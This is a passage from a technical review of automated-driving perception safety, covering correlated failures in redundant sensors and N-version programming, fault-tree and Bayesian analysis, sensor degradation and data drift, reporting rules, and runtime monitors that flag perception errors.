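Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the programs were small, the development process casual and the testing inadequate. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson quote these objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They point out that their programs failed less often than those in any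 UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that UCLA had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The objection about size has some merit, since the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested. Redundancy still helped in their experiment. A vote among three programs reduced the average failure rate roughly 18-fold, from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001.

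The other drawback of N-version programming was always its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions so cheap that people are experimenting with the idea again. But versions written by the same model may well share its mistakes.

### The case for separate channels

Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, has made the most prominent argument for relying on redundancy in automated cars. In many cars, software fuses camera, radar and lidar data into a single model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) calls such sensors complementary instead of redundant, because the model depends on all of them together. Mobileye builds two models, one from cameras alone and one from radar and lidar alone, and each has to detect everything that matters for driving. Amnon Shashua,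 the chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asks how likely they are to crash at the same moment.

This design has advantages over the 27 programs, which all received the same input, because a camera and a radar respond to different physical signals. Low sun can blind a camera and leave a radar unaffected. Littlewood and Miller recommend this kind of deliberate difference in method, and it could in principle produce fewer joint misses than if the sensors failed independently.

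Mobileye also runs two fleets of development cars, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. When a camera-only car misses a vehicle, there is no lidar to compensate, so developers can notice the weakness. This separation may be the most useful part of the scheme for finding hidden insufficiencies.

The company's boldest claim concerns testing. It says that separate channels reduce the driving needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. The mathematics is in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a Mobileye paper that considers three subsystems with a majority vote. If each misses with probability p, and any two miss together at most c times as often as independence predicts, the vote misses with a probability of at most

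3cp².

Each of the three possible pairs contributes at most cp². If c is close to 1, three subsystems with mediocre error rates combine into a system with a very low error rate. The paper argues that some pairs of sensors have uncorrelated errors.

### What the channels still share

Some triggers affect every sensor on a car. A parked lorry hides a pedestrian behind it from both the camera and the lidar, and heavy rain degrades both sensors. In the spray example, c is 81, although neither channel is unusually poor.

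The channels can share weaknesses unrelated to their sensors. Both networks may fail to recognise a kind of object, such as an electric scooter, if it was missing from the cities where both sets of training data were collected or from the labelling instructions for both. Adding a second sensor does not supply the missing training examples. Using separate fleets makes common data less likely, but people may still define the objects for both channels in the same way. Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes in geometry even though they worked on opposite sides of the United States.

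Measurements of how often the two channels miss the same object would settle much of this, but Mobileye's 2020 article gives none. BEVFusion missed the vehicle for 16 seconds despite having both camera and lidar data, so two sensors do not guarantee a detection. This is weak evidence against Mobileye, however, because a single system processed both sensors' data, and separate detectors might not have missed the vehicle at the same time.

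The rule for combining the channels matters too. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it fails to brake only when both miss a real one, but it also brakes for false obstacles that either one reports. If it brakes only when both agree, it avoids most false alarms but fails to brake whenever either channel misses a real obstacle. In the spray example, requiring agreement raises the rate of dangerous misses from 81 to about 1,900 in a million, which is worse than having one sensor.

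*The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of safety architectures, notes that unlike perception systems differ in many ways that do not matter, and that when their outputs are compared, any of these differences can trigger the fallback and stop the car. It also notes that a second model of the surroundings can expose an insufficiency in the first only if the second does not have the same problem at the same time.

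According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, BMW's Personal Pilot L3 switches to a safe fallback path when the car violates two or more safety constraints, each calculated from a single sensor channel. A false detection in one channel therefore cannot trigger the fallback by itself. Neither can a correct warning from only one channel, which has to take effect through a further channel that fuses all the sensors. The paper also states that ISO 26262 lets designers lower the integrity level of redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. By contrast, Mobileye's argument relies on combining channels that would not be good enough alone.

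Another approach is to vary the method as well as the sensor. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a main path, in which AI perception models feed a voter, and a separate fallback path that uses conventional, deterministic software. A gap in training data cannot affect the fallback software because it isn't trained on data, but thick fog could still make both paths fail.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

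Engineers usually analyse such combinations with a fault tree. It starts from an unwanted event, here "no channel reports the vehicle", and works down through logic gates to basic events. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the gate's inputs occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The analyst calculates the probability at an AND gate by multiplying the probabilities of its inputs. With "camera misses" and "radar misses" as basic events, the result is 1 in a million.

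Multiplying the probabilities of basic events is correct only if the events are independent, which Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, identifies as a basic assumption of fault trees. An analyst can account for the spray by adding it as its own event, with separate branches for misses that happen in spray and misses that happen without it, but has to think of the spray first. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a University of Ottawa thesis, adds that events in a fault tree either happen or do not. A drizzle and a downpour therefore count as the same event unless the analyst separates them.

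A Bayesian network represents the dependence directly, using variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. The car's network needs three variables, with arrows from "spray" to "camera misses" and to "radar misses", and it gives the correct probability that both sensors miss, 81 in a million. We can also use it to infer causes from effects. After the camera misses, the probability of spray rises from 1% to 90%, which is why the radar's chance of missing rises to 8.1%.

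The network still depends on the assumption that the two channels miss vehicles independently once we know whether there is spray. Suppose that half of all spray is light and causes no misses, and half is heavy and makes each channel miss 18% of vehicles. Each channel's average in spray is still 9%, but joint misses double to 162 in a million. A network with only the states "spray" and "no spray" would underestimate joint misses by half.

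Adee used a Bayesian network to link vehicles missed by a real lidar-based detector to causes that experts had proposed, including occlusion, reflections and weather. Adee then used statistical hypothesis tests to search the data for conditions the experts had left out, and found traffic density. Dense traffic could plausibly affect several sensors at once, because vehicles hide each other. But the case study concerned lidar-based detection, so it does not measure how often lidar and a camera miss the same vehicle.

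Dai converted fault trees into Bayesian networks in two case studies. In the object detection study, the network gave a probability of 45.76% for adverse weather and 58.72% for occlusion when detection had failed. The two add up to more than 100%, so at least 4.48% of the modelled failures must involve both. Judging how dangerous each condition is requires comparing its figure with how often the condition occurs overall, because a common condition will be present at many failures even if it causes few of them.

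In the case study on collisions, perception was the main source of risk, and missed or misclassified objects contributed 46.06 FIT. A detector that is weak in rain does not fail at a steady rate, so that figure would change with the climate.

### How much driving it would take

A manufacturer could count joint misses instead of modelling them, but this would take a very large amount of driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* puts the driving needed for direct validation at more than a billion hours, which is what 3.3 million cars would cover in a year. Even a billion hours without a dangerous miss would give only 63% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per billion hours. For 95% confidence, the cars would need to drive 3 billion hours without one.

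Testing two channels separately takes far less time than measuring how often they miss together, but it doesn't show whether their misses are independent. If they are, two channels that each miss once in about 32,000 hours would miss together once in a billion hours, counting each miss as affecting one whole hour. About 95,000 hours without a miss would demonstrate each channel's rate with 95% confidence. But if joint misses are 81 times as common as independence predicts, the same channels miss together once in 12 million hours, and the separate tests would not reveal the difference.

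In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli object to the assumption in N-version programming that versions fail independently. They argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. The same objection applies to a value of c that someone has assumed instead of measured.

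Disproving independence takes far fewer encounters than confirming it. If both channels miss the same vehicle in 81 of every million encounters, 37,000 encounters have a 95% chance of including at least one joint miss. Independent channels would produce an average of about 0.04 joint misses in that many encounters. Showing that the joint miss rate is as low as the 1 in a million expected under independence takes 3 million encounters without a joint miss.

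Checking these encounters also requires an outside reference, such as human labels, because if two sensors miss the same vehicle, comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

Engineers can drive much less if they test directly in the difficult condition. In spray, both channels miss the same vehicle in 0.81% of encounters, so about 370 encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss. Engineers would then multiply the miss rate they measure by how common spray is on the road. This would not test conditions that nobody has thought of, like traffic density in Adee's study.

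## Weaknesses that grow over months of use

The miss rates in these calculations apply to the car as engineers tested it. After the sale, its sensors get dirty and scratched, knocks shift them in their mounts, the traffic around the car changes, and the manufacturer replaces parts of its software. Any of these can gradually raise the miss rate. Other sensors, the tracker and the driver compensate for the extra misses at first, so the car may behave normally until little safety margin remains.

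### Dirty and ageing sensors

A film of dirt on a lidar's cover weakens both the outgoing laser pulses and the returning echoes. Echoes from distant and dark objects disappear first. The lidar reports no error, because an empty road also returns no echoes.

In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle approaching an obstacle at up to 80 km/h. In some runs they shortened the lidar's range, as fog or snow would. In others they added random noise to its measurements, which can represent dirt on the housing.

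| Degradation | Runs with hazardous behaviour | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 80, 60 or 45 m | None | None |
| Range of 30 m | 66% | 66% |
| Range of 20 or 15 m | All | All |
| Noise density of 0.15% or 0.30% | None | None |
| Noise density of 0.75% to 2.99% | All | None |
| Noise density of 5.97% | All | All |

The lidar could lose 44% of its range, from 80 metres to 45, with no visible effect on the driving. Losing another 15 metres led to a collision in two thirds of runs. If dirt and wear shortened the range by 1% a week, it would take about 57 weeks to fall to 45 metres and 98 weeks to fall to 30. The car would drive normally for more than a year and become dangerous at some point in the following nine months.

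With added noise, the vehicle behaved hazardously long before it hit anything, so counting near misses would have given a warning. Hazardous behaviour and collisions began at the same step when the range shrank instead.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues turned these results into a risk estimate by assuming that each further step of degradation is about 2.7 times less likely than the one before. That assumption may suit weather, because storms pass, but a scratched cover stays scratched until somebody replaces it.

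Blockage checks look for signs of obstruction in a sensor's data, such as a patch of the image that stays blurred while the car moves, or unusually few radar echoes. Slow losses are hard to catch this way because a check that compares this week's echoes with last week's has to find a change of 1%, which is far smaller than the difference between a busy street and an empty one. Comparing the sensor's current performance with its performance when new would show the whole loss, provided the software compares similar roads.

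*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, provides some evidence on how such checks perform. It examines Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 assistant that relies only on cameras. The software is supposed to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In the nine crashes under investigation, it missed conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no warning until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later version of the check might have made a difference in three of these crashes. The crashes involved poor visibility rather than dirty lenses, and because the investigation starts from crashes, it cannot show how often the check works.

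### Sensors out of alignment

Perception software has to know which way each sensor points. If a sensor turns by an angle θ and the software still uses the old direction, an object at distance d appears to be

d × tan θ

to one side of its true position. An error of 1° moves a vehicle 80 metres away by 1.4 metres. An error of 2.5° moves it by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane.

The car travelling at 20 metres per second has to start braking 40 metres before the stopped vehicle. With a 2.5° error, the vehicle first appears to be in the next lane. At 40 metres its measured position is still off by 1.75 metres, so its centre appears to be on the lane marking, and the planner may reasonably calculate that there is room to pass.

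Expósito Jiménez and colleagues list wrong calibration, gravel roads and potholes as possible causes of misalignment. In its introduction to the 2022 standard, ISO also mentions that vibration can make a sensor's output noisy, depending on where and how the sensor is mounted.

A misaligned sensor gives few signs of trouble. It still detects every object with the usual confidence scores, and the error in their positions hardly changes from one frame to the next, so the tracker follows them smoothly. Fusion can also hide the error, because software that merges camera and radar data has to tolerate small differences in position. It may average a 1.4-metre radar error down to 0.7 metres without recording a disagreement.

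Engineers can check a sensor's alignment while the car is moving by tracking stationary objects. When the car drives straight ahead, signs and parked vehicles should appear to move straight backwards. If the sensor has turned by 1°, their paths tilt by 1°, or 0.7 metres sideways for every 40 metres of travel. If the software can measure the tilt of a single path to within 0.5° and the errors are independent, averaging 100 paths reduces the uncertainty to 0.05°, which is small enough to reveal a slow drift long before it matters.

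Averaging does not remove an error that is the same every time. If a bent axle makes the car travel at a slight angle to its own body, the check will report that angle as a sensor error. Comparing two sensors avoids this problem, but it fails if both sit on the same bracket and turn together.

Once the software has measured the angle, the software can correct for it. The correction keeps the car safe but also hides a loose bracket, much as an error-correcting code hides a stuck memory cell if it corrects the errors without reporting them. Engineers can avoid this by recording every correction and setting a limit on the total.

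### Surroundings that move away from the training data

A network's weights stay the same after training while traffic changes. Engineers call a gradual change in a network's inputs "data drift", and the arrival of electric scooters was one example.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of familiar road users and 20% of riders of some new kind of vehicle. If those riders grow from nothing to 5% of traffic over three years, the overall miss rate rises to

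0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

The error rate nearly doubles, but the average rise is less than 0.03 percentage points a month. Engineers who rerun the original tests every month will see no change, because the test images contain none of the new vehicles.

Hospitals have measured this kind of change more directly, because they keep dated images from the same place for years. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays that an Ontario hospital group took before and after COVID-19 arrived. A network scored each image for 14 conditions. The study measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with a condition higher than a random image without it. The average AUC across the conditions barely moved during the first wave, but a statistical test that compared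 the images and the network's outputs with earlier ones detected a change after a delay.

Kore and colleagues also artificially changed the mix of patients. When they raised the share from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions changed more. An average over all road users would similarly hide a change in the scores for scooter riders.

The tests need a lot of data. With samples of 4,000 images, the method detected a 40% increase in the share of male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases tested. A large radiology provider might take days to collect 4,000 chest X-rays, and a small one might take months. Sensitivity also varied for no obvious reason. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase.

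A detected shift may be harmless, as the steady AUC in Ontario suggests. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports a similar case outside imaging. In mid-2023, a monitor at Clalit Health Services detected a shift in a blood-test value that a model used to predict hospital admissions. The shift could have altered the model's scores if that value had carried more weight. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* treats whether a chest X-ray monitor can detect a shift and whether the shift does harm as separate questions. For a car, a drift alarm is therefore a reason to label new images and measure the miss rate again.

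### Updates that change one element

Suppose a car's tracker ignores any detection with a confidence below 0.5. The manufacturer installs a new detector that is better at telling vehicles from background but generally reports lower confidence. The old detector gave a distant grey trailer 0.55, and the new one gives it 0.45. The tracker still uses the same threshold, so the trailer no longer reaches the object list. The new detector passes its own tests with a higher score than the old one, and both components work as specified, so neither raises an alarm.

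*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) measured the same effect in breast screening. The researchers trained a network to recognise cancer in mammograms. Using images from one manufacturer's scanner, they set its threshold at the point where its sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) equalled its specificity (the share of healthy cases it passes). They then applied the network to images from three other manufacturers' scanners.

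The balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially on all three new scanners, but the AUC held up because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score drops by the same amount, the order stays the same, but many cancers fall below the threshold. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, shows only part of the shift.

| Scanner | Youden's index with the old threshold | After correction |
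|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare | 0.644 | 0.640 |

An index of 0.651 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 83% each. An index of 0.295 could mean that the network flags nearly every cancer along with two thirds of the healthy images, or that it clears nearly every healthy image but misses two thirds of the cancers. On the Siemens and GE scanners, the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed, but the index hardly did because a gain in one offset a loss in the other.

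Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update that sharpened one scanner's images, and the balance changed suddenly and substantially. AI developers have no control over the updates that scanner manufacturers release, and a radiologist might simply welcome the sharper picture. *The impact of updated imaging software*, a study of breast ultrasound, found that some models handled an update well while others generalised poorly.

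The shift was visible in the distribution of the network's scores, which can be computed without knowing who has cancer. The correction converts each new score to the old scale by matching percentiles, so a score in the top 5% on the new scanner counts as a score in the top 5% on the old one. As few as 250 cases were enough, which a service screening 50 women a day would collect in a week. The method assumes that the mix of patients has stayed the same. If cancer became more common, matching percentiles would cancel out the rise in high scores and the network would miss the additional cancers.

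According to NHTSA, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and developed its check for degraded vision as part of that change. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla to compare performance across versions and to define the "regressions" mentioned in its internal documents. In software engineering, a regression is something that works less well after an update than it did before.

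### How long a decline goes unnoticed

Confirmed results are the most direct measure of accuracy, but often the slowest. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that they may arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive.

Suppose a breast-screening network's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. A clinic would need about 69 confirmed cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a conventional statistical test. If 8 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, the clinic would have to screen about 8,600 women, then wait for biopsies and for the cancers the network missed to be found.

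The share of women the network recalls for further tests is available the same day. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment at two screening services, where researchers reviewed this figure after about two weeks. The AI's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, both above target, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier test on stored images, so it would not have revealed the problem.

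Two weeks is a good result for a planned review of a large error. The recall rate also varied widely from week to week, which would make a slow drift much harder to see. Recalling too few women would be more dangerous than recalling too many, because the clinic would have less work and nobody would complain until the missed cancers appeared.

For slow changes, engineers can add up small deviations. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists one such method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, among those that researchers have tried for clinical AI. Each week the software calculates

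S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − μ − k),

where x is this week's figure, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for chance variation. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

Suppose a fleet of cars normally logs 10 disagreements between camera and radar per 1,000 km, with a standard deviation of 2 from week to week, and the average creeps up to 13. With k = 1 and h = 10, S grows by about 2 a week and the alarm comes after roughly six weeks. An alarm set to go off in any single week above 16, three standard deviations over the norm, would take about fifteen weeks on average. The chart works only if μ stays fixed, because if the software keeps updating μ, it will rise along with the disagreement rate.

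### Early signs across a fleet

Accidents are too rare to reveal most weaknesses early. Suppose a weakness causes one crash per 100 million km, and 1,000 cars with it each drive 15,000 km in a year. Together they cover 15 million km, and the chance that the weakness causes no crashes that year is e^(−0.15), or 86%. If the weakness becomes three times as dangerous, the chance is still 64%. But if there are 100 near misses for every crash, the expected number of near misses rises from 15 to 45, which is hard to overlook.

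A clean record also covers only the condition the cars were in when the data was collected. If most of a fleet is a year old, its record contains almost no evidence about five-year-old lenses. Favourable comparisons with human drivers have the same limit. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile. That is strong evidence about their overall safety so far, but an average over four cities cannot show whether one weakness is growing.

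Manufacturers can watch for several signs of faults before an accident happens. Disagreements between sensors show that at least one is wrong. Driver interventions can also expose errors that every sensor shares, but interventions are harder to interpret because drivers also take over out of impatience or habit, and may intervene less as they come to trust the system. Near misses are most closely related to accidents, but the car often has to measure them with the same sensors that are in doubt, so the log will omit a near miss with a vehicle that no sensor detected.

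Engineers can also compare the cars in a fleet with one another. If 1,000 cars pass the same road sign and one places it 1.4 metres to the left of where the others do, that car probably has a misaligned sensor, and nobody has to survey the sign to find this out. Such comparisons can't expose a gap in training data that every car shares. Sorting the records by software version, sensor age and region can show whether a problem began with an update, grows with wear or depends on local traffic.

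### What manufacturers must watch and report

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added clause 13, on the period after customers start using a function. It covers which topics to observe in the field and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 goes further for AI, calling for planning for operation, collecting field data, evaluating the risk the data reveals and choosing countermeasures. It also calls for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, so a safety case that was sound at the time of sale does not automatically stay valid. The clause treats retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment together, which addresses the danger of replacing a detector that was tested only on its own.

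Both documents are voluntary standards. A United Nations regulation on automated driving systems would make similar duties conditions for approval in the countries that apply it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for the regulation on 24 June 2026. It was not yet in force at the start of December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

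According to UN News (2026), manufacturers would need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and would have to monitor and report its performance continuously. Session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describe the regulation as relying more on these duties and on the safety case than on pass/fail tests. Draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". A high threshold would exclude most of the early signs of weaknesses that grow slowly.

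The United States collects reports of crashes only. Under a standing order from 2021, named companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving system or a Level 2 assistant was on in the 30 seconds before the crash. They must report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the order also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing and, in monthly reports, some that cause only property damage.

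In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA sought approval to continue collecting these reports for three more years and said it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It declined to add near misses or successful automatic interventions because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to require mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism, and it can reveal a defect before many people are hurt, but a crash is a late sign of a weakness that has grown over two years.

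The reports also have gaps. NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of the crashes the agency was investigating. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) notes that redactions in the federal records restrict what the public can learn from them.

In medicine, Kore and colleagues describe technical and regulatory guidelines that call for evaluating a model on the patients it will serve and monitoring it afterwards. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* adds that, under current guidance, hospitals should decide in advance how they will respond to a monitor's alarm. For instance, a clinic could stop using the network's threshold until staff have checked it against 250 recent cases.

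## Monitors that judge perception while it runs

A runtime monitor is a component that assesses, during operation, whether a perception output can be trusted. Weekly statistics can show that a fleet's miss rate is rising, but they cannot warn one car that it has missed a vehicle stopped 80 metres ahead. The correct answer is not available during operation, so monitors check for indirect signs of error in the image, the network's internal calculations, its output, or data from another sensor.

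### Checks on the incoming image

The simplest monitors raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They measured the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in every training image. For each property, they fitted a curve to the measurements and set limits that excluded the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. During a landing, the software measures the same four properties and rejects the image if any is outside its limits.

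This check reacts to fog or a dazzled camera, which change the whole image. It misses an unusual vehicle on an ordinary road in ordinary light, because the vehicle hardly changes the average brightness.

An autoencoder is a network that examines the content more closely by compressing an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuilding it. It rebuilds an image well if the image resembles its training data and badly if not, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests unfamiliar input. But a small object contributes little to the total difference. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, found that an autoencoder could not pick out strange objects when they gave it whole images. Giving it only the area around each detected object worked better, but then it could not check anything the detector had missed.

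Other input checks don't use the image. Dario and colleagues also compare the aircraft's position and angle with the limits of a normal approach, such as a roll of no more than 10°. Fixed rules like these are far easier to verify than a network, but they only show that the aircraft is where the designers expected it to be.

### Checks inside the network

A network's internal values can look abnormal even when the image does not. The box monitor that Dario and colleagues used works as follows.

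1. Run the trained detector on its training images. For each object it reports, record the vector z of raw scores from the last layer before the output.
2. Discard the vectors that belong to wrong detections.
3. Sort the remaining vectors into groups of similar ones.
4. For each group j and each component i of the vector, store the lowest value l(j,i) and the highest value u(j,i). These limits form a box.
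5. During operation, calculate z for every reported object. Accept the object if some box j contains it, meaning that l(j,i) ≤ z(i) ≤ u(j,i) for every i. Otherwise raise an alarm.

Suppose the vectors have two components and the only box runs from 2 to 5 in the first and from −3 to −1 in the second. The monitor accepts an object with the vector (4, −2) and raises an alarm for (4, 0). The range checks that catch flipped bits work the same way, but their limits are so wide that only extreme values exceed them.

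Wrong detections tend to have unusual vectors that would stretch the boxes, so discarding them keeps the boxes small. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested a simple box monitor on image classifiers in 54 scenarios. Leaving out the wrong answers raised the average share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%. In both cases, 68% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

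A box monitor checks only the objects that the detector reports, so it cannot catch a missed vehicle, which has no vector to compare with the boxes. TRIM, a program that Yatbaz and colleagues trained to predict missed road users, avoids this problem by summarising a whole lidar frame. It calculates five statistics, including the mean and the maximum, for each channel of the detector's activations. A small network then processes the statistics from four successive frames together, but it cannot identify which road user is missing, or where.

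### Uncertainty about the output

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each object, and the simplest monitor rejects objects with low scores. But Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) point out in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* that modern networks tend to be overconfident and can be wrong with a high score. They suggest calibration, which rescales the scores to match how often the network is right.

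Calibration does not help with missed objects, which may have no score at all. When Yatbaz and colleagues used the detector's highest confidence score in each frame to predict misses, the result was worse than guessing (0.436, where guessing gives 0.5). They think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes the highest score likely to be higher.

Other methods estimate uncertainty without relying on the score. An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and treats disagreement as a warning. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network several times with random parts switched off. Both can fail when a gap in the training data leads all the networks or runs to the same wrong answer.

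### Rules about time

Real vehicles do not vanish for a tenth of a second or turn into pedestrians. Engineers can write such expectations as formal rules and check them against the object list. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, give this rule, here in slightly simplified notation:

∀ id₁: (P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ M(id₁)) ⇒ ⊖ ∃ id₂: (id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7)

P is the confidence score, M is true if the object is well away from the edges of the image, and ⊖ means "in the previous frame". So if the detector reports an object with confidence above 0.8, and the object is not near the edge, it must also have reported that object in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. Adding the condition C(id₂) = C(id₁), where C is the object's class, would also catch an object whose label changes from "car" to "pedestrian".

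Suppose the detector reports the stopped vehicle in the first frame, misses it in the second and reports it again in the third. The rule checks each detection against earlier frames, so it raises an alarm only when the detector reports the vehicle again. If that never happens, there is no alarm. A rule that checked each detection against later frames would catch the disappearance, but the monitor would have to wait for those frames. The backward-looking rule also raises a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector immediately and correctly reports the pedestrian with high confidence.

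Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the monitor's speed (about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects) but not how many errors it catches. Choosing the limits is also difficult. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) tests a rule that an object's class probability must not fall by more than 10% within two seconds unless the frame rate also drops. One object in a sequence of only six real frames broke the rule, which the researchers call too strict. They had also numbered the objects by hand. A real tracker can confuse two objects, and a rule that relies on its numbering will then compare two different objects as if they were the same one.

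Like the stability scores for detectors, these rules cannot catch an error that stays the same, such as a trailer missing from every frame.

### Comparison with another sensor

A monitor can also match the camera's object list with the radar's by position and raise an alarm for any object that appears in only one list. Unlike a rule about time, this check can reveal a vehicle that the camera never detects, if the radar does.

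The second sensor can check only what it measures. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor can confirm that something is ahead but not whether it is a pedestrian or a vehicle, so it cannot reveal that the camera has confused them. Stopping for everything the laser detects would avoid the problem, but the car would then stop far too often.

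### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, although their purpose is to catch wrong outputs. A network can interpret an unfamiliar image correctly, and it can also make mistakes on familiar ones. Researchers call an unfamiliar input "out of distribution", and Guérin and colleagues call an input that the network gets wrong "out of model scope".

Guérin and colleagues measured how many of two networks' errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They simulated the detector using the known origin of every test image. In most tests with images of entirely new categories, it missed more than 7% of the errors, because the networks also got some familiar images wrong. It missed a larger share in tests with blurred or brightened images and in tests with deliberate attacks.

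These figures may flatter the method, since they depend on how many of the test images are unfamiliar. Suppose a network is wrong about 6% of familiar images and every unfamiliar one. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect check catches

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06) ≈ 94%

of the errors. If only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, which is probably closer to everyday driving, the same calculation gives 1.6%.

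Rejecting everything unfamiliar also discards correct outputs. Guérin and colleagues show that brightening the images lowers one classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct outputs for every wrong one.

*Monitizer* (2024), which presents software for tuning and comparing such monitors, takes the cautious view that a network's answer to an unfamiliar input is unreliable, however high its confidence score. This is clearly right when the network has no label for the object, but rejecting a slightly bright image mostly reduces availability. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) instead judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. That is the better test for safety, though it requires labelled examples of the network's errors, which are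 hard to collect for conditions nobody has anticipated.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could identify the images in which a detector had missed a person. On 2,693 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, three common checks for unfamiliar images scored between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. On a second collection, with cartoons, sketches and bad weather, they scored between 0.524 and 0.689, so unfamiliarity is a more useful sign when the images are unusual.

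### How well monitors perform

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors together on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The detector made an error in 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for the position of the bounding box. The table gives the shares of wrong and good outputs that each monitor rejected, calculated from the published figures. It also includes two settings of TRIM from the tests on nuScenes driving data.

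| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms on good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Runway: aircraft position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Runway: image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Runway: box monitor | 20% | 8% |
| Runway: all three together | 48% | 39% |
| TRIM, less sensitive setting | 50% | 24% |
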